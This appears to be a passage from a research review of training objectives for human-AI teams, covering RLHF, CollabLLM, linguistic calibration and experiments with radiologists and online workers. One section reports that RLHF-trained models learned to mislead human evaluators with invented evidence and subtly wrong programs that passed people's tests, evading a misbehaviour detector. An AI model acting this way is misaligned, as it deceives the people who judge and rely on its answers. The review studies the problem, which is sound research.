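| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Coordination between players' actions | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The joint score that people achieved with an agent predicted ratings less well than several measures taken without any people. However, this ranking depends on whether the analysis includes one of the eight agents, which chose its moves at random. Without that agent, the joint score predicts ratings slightly better than the self-play score, but still less well than coordination or variety. The measures taken without people have only one value per agent, so with seven or eight agents, some other difference between the agents could explain the correlations. The safer finding is that the joint score predicts little,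 since it accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings when the random agent is left out.

Siu and colleagues also gave players a button for marking a teammate's move as questionable. In 43% of the clicks that followed an AI playing a card, the AI had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues propose rewarding agents for avoiding moves that seem irrational, as well as for scoring. This could make people more willing to work with an AI, but it would also discourage good moves whose purpose becomes clear only later.

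### From the next word to the end of the conversation

Language models first learn by log-loss on the next token, which is a word or part of one. For a text with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, the model that minimizes it reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If people in that text answered a certain kind of request directly 95% of the time and began with a question the other 5%, the model will do the same, regardless of which works better for the user.

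Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each reply a score $r$. The usual loss is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})}}$$

Preference training also uses log-loss, but to predict which of two replies people prefer. Each reply gets a score. If the preferred reply scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance of that preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The language model then learns to write replies with high scores. In the standard setup, the score covers a single reply, before the user has done anything with it.

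Suppose a user asks for a program that splits a text into words but doesn't say whether to remove punctuation. If 60% of such users want it removed, a program that removes it is right 60% of the time. If half of the other users notice the problem and get it corrected, 80% end up with the right program. Asking first might raise this to 90%, but a judge who sees only the first reply will probably prefer the program, because a question solves nothing yet. A good objective can't simply reward questions, though, because if 90% of users wanted punctuation removed, answering directly would succeed 95% of the time and be better than asking.

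### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by how the conversation is likely to turn out. For each reply the model might give, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user has a hidden goal, such as a particular article or a program that meets certain requirements. A scoring function then rates the whole conversation, and the average over several simulated continuations becomes the reward for the original reply:

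$$\text{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\,m_j,\,\text{future})\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's reply at turn $j$. The score for a conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t)\approx S(\text{final answer},\,y)-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

$S$ compares the final answer with a reference solution $y$. The second term penalizes length and is capped at 1, and $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how interactive the conversation was. The developer can use the reward directly, or use it to choose the better of two replies and train the model to prefer that one. The last column below shows results for the second method, applied while the model continues to generate new conversations.

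Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it with simulated users on writing, programming and mathematics. They compared it with the same model before this training, with and without a prompt to ask questions.

| Measure | Original model | With prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
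| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, writing | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, programming | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline, with absolute gains between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity, which the reward included directly, rose much more. If the reward scores document similarity from 0 to 1, the writing model gained 0.018 for a better document and 0.30 for a more interactive conversation. A developer who cares mainly about the document would need to weight these terms differently.

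The trained model's conversations also used 8–18% fewer tokens than the prompted model's. A second test on the writing task compared rewards that account for later turns with rewards for the immediate reply. Accounting for later turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity. This test is better evidence for the method than the table, because both models in it had extra training.

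Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request similar to the punctuation example. The original model wrote a program that removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the final version was still wrong after the simulated user's corrections. CollabLLM first asked about the user's requirements and then wrote a program that passed every test. Under a reward for task success alone, both first replies scored zero, because one was wrong and the other contained no program. The look-ahead reward was clearly higher for the question.

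The tendency to ask also carried over to a different task with both ambiguous and clear questions. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, the change is an improvement only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

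### Results with real users

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They report 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those using the original model. CollabLLM users also took 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions.

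These results suggest that training with simulated users can help real users. However, the participants rated their own documents, and those who enjoyed the conversation may have rated the result more generously. Ratings from independent readers would be stronger evidence that the writing improved. Some participants also complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given.

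### Rewarding text for the forecasts it leads to

CollabLLM's reward needs a finished product to compare with a reference solution. Often, though, a person reads a text and uses it later to make a decision. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, address this case by scoring the reader's forecast. If $z$ is the text, $x$ a question that the reader later faces, and $f(x,z)_y$ the probability the reader then gives to the true answer $y$, the reward is

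$$R=\ln f(x,z)_y$$

This is log-loss with the sign reversed. The method still uses a proper scoring rule, but applies it to the reader's forecast instead of the model's own output, much as Vodrahalli and colleagues did for displayed confidence. This avoids having to calibrate the text itself, which has no single stated probability because one paragraph may contain many claims hedged with phrases like "I am fairly sure".

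For example, suppose a patient has condition A with probability 60% and condition B otherwise.

| Text about the patient | Reader's probability for A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is A | 95% | −1.23 |
| Doesn't mention the diagnosis | 50% | −0.69 |
| Gives A 60% and B 40% | 60% | −0.67 |

The overconfident text leaves the reader worse off than a text with no diagnosis. The honest text scores best, but only narrowly, because 60% is not much more informative than 50%. The reward also depends on how readers interpret the wording. If they take "probably A" to mean 60%, that phrase gets the same reward as the number. If they discount all machine-written advice, training will favour stronger wording that brings their forecast back to 60%.

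Training has two stages. In the first, the developer generates many answers to the same request, and another language model summarises them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. The model learns to write such summaries. In the second, reinforcement learning trains the model to increase its reward. Asking people for a forecast at every step would cost too much, so Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader, in which one network lists the possible answers found in the text and another gives each a probability.

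Because the second network assigns each answer a probability separately, the probabilities may not add up to 1. A text that led it to give both A and B 100% would get a reward of zero, the highest possible. Band and colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda$ times the difference between the total and 1 from the reward. They prove that this makes the score strictly proper again if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. In this example, the dishonest text would then score below −1, worse than the honest text's −0.67.

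They trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and compared it with versions trained only to be factually correct. On the trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the new model, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. In automated evaluations, calibration also improved on science questions and on biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. Its calibration was comparable to that of systems using the much stronger GPT-4, although it got far more facts wrong. Calibration can therefore improve without the model learning more facts.

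Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the experiment tests whether a text accurately conveys the model's knowledge rather than whether it adds to what a doctor already knows. To train a model to add to a doctor's knowledge, a developer would need a surrogate reader that starts with some of the doctor's information.

### When people approve of wrong answers

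RLHF is attractive because it needs only people's judgements of replies, not a reference solution. But when errors are hard to see, people can approve of replies that are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and correctness on two-choice questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could check by writing and running their own tests.

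For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward fitted to human judgements of similar answers and another on a reward fitted to general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's errors before RLHF | People's errors after RLHF | Rise in approval of wrong outputs |
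|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models themselves hardly became more accurate. In the reading task, people decided which of the two answers was right, so their error rate is also the error rate of the final decision. With the first reward, team accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

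Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty arguments. The programs the models wrote became harder to read and passed the tests people tended to write, but were still partly wrong. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and a method that was 99.3% successful at detecting deliberately planted misbehaviour did no better than chance on these errors.

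The programming result is somewhat less surprising than the others, because Wen and colleagues chose the reward to resemble people's weak checks. The reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness. The reading model trained on general preferences is a fairer test of ordinary practice. All the models were small by current standards, and people with more time would catch more errors.

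The study also found that people became more confident in their wrong judgements. But in the programming task, stated confidence is not a good measure of what people believed because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the payment was not a proper scoring rule. A right judgement paid \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75%, while a wrong one paid \$1 at full confidence and \$2 at 75%. Someone who was only guessing would therefore expect \$5 from claiming certainty and \$3 from claiming 75%.

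The timing of users' ratings also matters. In Wu and colleagues' 2025 user study, ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One user complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Ratings collected late in a conversation can therefore capture problems that aren't apparent in a single reply, but not errors that the user never discovers. To catch those, the developer needs an independent check of the result.

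### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

CollabLLM and linguistic calibration both depend on simulated people, and a wrong assumption about them can change which behaviour training favours. In the punctuation example, half of the users who received the wrong program noticed. If simulated users noticed every time, answering directly would always succeed in the end, and training would discourage asking the question. Asking is worthwhile only if users miss more than a quarter of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 65% of wrong answers after RLHF with the task-specific reward, so a simulated user who catches nearly every error could be badly misleading.

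*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should evaluate people and AI together instead of comparing AI with people working alone. It recommends simulated users for rapid early tests, but not as a substitute for real participants. Simulated users are probably less biased, tired, emotional and varied than real people. Developers could vary the simulated users, as some of the Overcooked researchers varied their agents' partners, but would still need to check that the varied users resemble real people.

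Records of real use also provide evidence. Kulveit and colleagues point to recent editions of the Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic reports the longest tasks that users complete successfully with its models. This implicitly measures the user and model as a team, because users choose suitable tasks, correct the model and do some of the work. But the figure could also rise because users get better at choosing tasks, so a developer can't tell from it alone whether a new training objective helped.

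Kulveit and colleagues warn that before developers use a signal from such records as a reward, they need to know what it measures. For example, a conversation may be short because the user got what they needed or because they gave up. A model trained to make real conversations shorter would earn the same reward in both cases.

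## What experiments with people show

Any objective used to train a model for a human-AI team requires some description of how the person behaves. Researchers have obtained this description in four ways, and each leaves something untested.

| Source of human behaviour | Proposals tested this way | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| An assumed rule | Bansal and colleagues' expected team utility; Mozannar and Sontag's "defer" class on CIFAR-10 | Whether people follow the rule |
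| Logged answers | Joint training by Wilder and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues | Whether people answer the same way once the system picks their cases |
| Simulation from annotations or other records | Pugnana and colleagues' enriched model; Wolczynski and colleagues' fitted acceptance; Amin and colleagues' two specialists | How people react to the advice itself |
| Live participants | Mahmood and colleagues' confidence weights; Vodrahalli and colleagues' confidence display; Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's prediction sets; Carroll and colleagues' game partners; CollabLLM; Band and colleagues' linguistic calibration | Months of use, and mostly also use by experts |

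Kulveit and colleagues reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment, and many of the proposals have not reached that stage.

A direct test of log-loss would give people advice from two versions of the same model, one trained on ordinary log-loss and the other trained to improve the team's decisions, and compare the final decisions. Of the live experiments in the table, only the one by Mahmood and colleagues clearly does this. Their team-trained model still used log-loss, but gave more weight to cases where people are unsure. The confidence-display experiment changed only the confidence number people saw. The CollabLLM user study comes closer to a direct test, but it compared the new model with one that had no extra training.

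No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with doctors or other professionals. Recent trials have tended to change what people see. For example, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw ordinary AI advice with clinicians whose system could withhold it. Withholding advice reduced the harm from relying too much on the AI, but clinicians then missed more positive cases. This result helps decide when to show advice but not which loss to train with.

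### How teams perform on average

There is much more evidence on human-AI teams in general. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

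$$g=\frac{\text{team's average score}-\text{baseline's average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of −0.23 means the team was 2.3 points less accurate than the baseline.

| Comparison | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
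| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the teams did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gain for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it differs from the result for decisions by a statistically significant amount.

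These averages don't measure how much training on log-loss hurts team performance. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded features such as the type of AI and whether it showed explanations or confidence, but not the training objective. Developers had built most of the systems without a team in mind, so there is no group of team-trained models to compare them with. The performance losses show room for improvement, but not whether a different training objective would achieve it.

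Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two results that suggest a team's accuracy depends a lot on the person. An AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews, and the team reached 69%, less than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the team reached 90%. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both teams usually had a correct answer to choose from. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

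The meta-analysis can also show a loss when team utility rises, because most of the experiments didn't deduct anything for people's effort. In the earlier example with two features, pairing the person with the model that uses feature B lowers accuracy from 100% to 97% but raises utility from 0.50 to 0.59.

A follow-up with almost entirely different studies found the same pattern for generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* that human-AI teams did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53, from 420 papers). The teams did worse than the better of people or AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers), but only 54 experiments allowed that comparison. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation between studies. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers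 checked only small samples, so the figures are less certain than those from 2024.

### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They treated the average judgement of five senior chest specialists as the right answer.

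The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists'. Combining its predictions statistically with the radiologists' own gave 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. But when they saw the AI's predictions, their accuracy didn't improve on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history did reduce the average error in their stated probabilities, by 4%.

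The zero average conceals gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it was unsure itself, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. A rational person with correct beliefs would not lose accuracy on average from extra information, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a human model that allows for mistakes:

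$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=d\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\,\Lambda$$

Here $p$ is the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's prediction and $p'$ is the probability afterwards. $\Lambda$ measures the strength of the AI's evidence. For a rational person, $b$ and $d$ are both 1. The radiologists' $d$ was close to 1, but their $b$ was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

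The second mistake can make a simple correction backfire. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and for one patient the radiologist estimates a 30% chance and the AI estimates 40%. If both estimates come from the same shadow on the X-ray and the radiologist has read it more precisely, the AI's estimate adds no information and the right answer is still 30%.

| Radiologist's response | Final estimate |
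|---|---|
| Recognises that the AI adds nothing | 30% |
| Treats the AI as independent, with half weight ($b=0.5$) | 41% |
| Treats the AI as independent, with full weight | 53% |

A developer who noticed only the low weight might display 64% instead of 40% to compensate. The radiologist would then arrive at 53%, further from the truth. This is a risk for any method that fits the displayed confidence to people without modelling what they already know.

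*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people don't automatically turn calibrated probabilities into the best decisions. The usual defence of log-loss assumes they do. However, Agarwal and colleagues tested only one AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a differently trained one would have done better. They recommend giving most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information correctly.

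Their data may help developers build such systems. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses 4,770 of the X-ray readings to study the choice between the AI, a radiologist, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Half of the readings come from radiologists who saw the prediction, so the method needs no assumptions about how they respond to it. But a retrained model would produce different probabilities, and the data don't include radiologists' responses to those.

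### A quiz tournament where teams did better

Teams can outperform their members when the members have different strengths. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In the collaborative rounds, up to three people agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

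| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI for each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

People's final answers differed from both AIs' answers 7.7% of the time. The team could have scored at most 77.6% by always choosing an AI's answer, so at least 4.1 percentage points of its score came from the cases where people overruled both AIs. People were therefore right in more than half of those cases.

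The result shows what is possible under favourable conditions. The question writers tried to write questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. The final answer also benefited from more discussion, and no comparison group had that extra discussion without the AIs.

The tournament is also relevant to two assumptions behind team objectives. When players justified a choice by citing the AIs' stated confidence, they were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because different systems' confidence levels weren't comparable. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt another AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The agreement seems to have reinforced people's mistakes, which is a reason for caution about training a model to agree with confident people. Amin and colleagues' two-model simulation assumes that such agreement builds useful trust.

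### When an employer can see who relies on AI

People may also follow advice less often because of how it looks to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to classify 50 blurred images each. For each image, they chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI that was 85% accurate, and could then switch to it. An HR specialist would rate them for possible further work. The specialist saw everyone's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

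| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The workers' first answers were about equally accurate in both groups, but those whose reliance was visible rejected more good advice and didn't become better at choosing when to switch. Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. He also told half of the workers whose reliance was visible that the specialist knew about their strong work record, but this made no difference.

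Their concern had some basis. When some of the workers later rated one another, they deducted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI whenever their confidence in their own answer is below 85%, but a worker who expects this penalty should switch only when it is below 49%.

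### Why a human model may not carry over

Almog's experiment changed workers' threshold for accepting advice without changing the AI or the task. A developer who fitted a model of human behavior to the private group would have overestimated how often the other workers accept advice.

A small change in the threshold can also change which model is best. In the two-feature example, suppose feature A is right 80% of the time instead of 74%. At the usual 75% threshold, the person accepts all of A's advice and the team earns 0.60, compared with 0.59 with B. Now suppose the person loses 0.14 in reputation by accepting advice, which raises the threshold to 82%. The person rejects all of A's advice, and the team earns 0.50. With B it still earns 0.59, leaving out the loss in reputation. If there is more than a 10% chance that users will have the higher threshold, B is the better choice. A developer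 can therefore do better by training for a range of plausible thresholds than for the most likely one.

Other studies differ on whether people trust AI too little or too much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave too little weight to AI recommendations expressed in words, as the radiologists did with probabilities. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists reading mammograms followed many deliberately wrong suggestions. With wrong suggestions, the share of cases rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The AI suggested a category instead of a probability, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

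People also change with experience. In the quiz tournament, when the two AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds, although the topics changed too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who used an AI in ordinary clinical work to detect blood clots in the lungs. They differed considerably in how they used it, and their habits changed over time. They also accepted its negative findings more readily than its positive ones, so a single confidence threshold would misrepresent their behavior.

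### Retraining the model or changing the conditions

No experiment has compared these two approaches directly. The two closest experiments both asked online participants to classify images. Weighted training raised team accuracy by seven points in Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, while making reliance private raised accuracy by 2.7 points in Almog's. But Mahmood and colleagues stopped training their models at about human accuracy, which may have made the choice of loss matter more than it would for a stronger model. In Almog's experiment, workers whose reliance was private could have gained another 5.9 points by copying every recommendation, without any change to the AI.

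Instructions and incentives have had less success. Agarwal and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 examples of the AI's output and tested their understanding before the experiment, but the radiologists still misused its predictions. Offering some of them a \$120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In 2026, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that studies with explanations reported larger gains over people working alone.

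A better trial would randomly assign people to one of two models and one of two interfaces, so that researchers could measure both effects and see whether they add up. If teams are about 70% accurate, a standard calculation suggests the trial would need roughly 700 answers per model to detect a seven-point gain, but 10,000 to detect the 1.8-point gain from the single behaviour-aware model in Amin and colleagues' simulation. At the \$7.50 to \$13 per reading that Agarwal and colleagues paid most of their radiologists, 10,000 readings for each of the two models would cost \$150,000 to \$260,000 in total. Having the same radiologists work under every condition, as Agarwal and colleagues did, would reduce the number needed.
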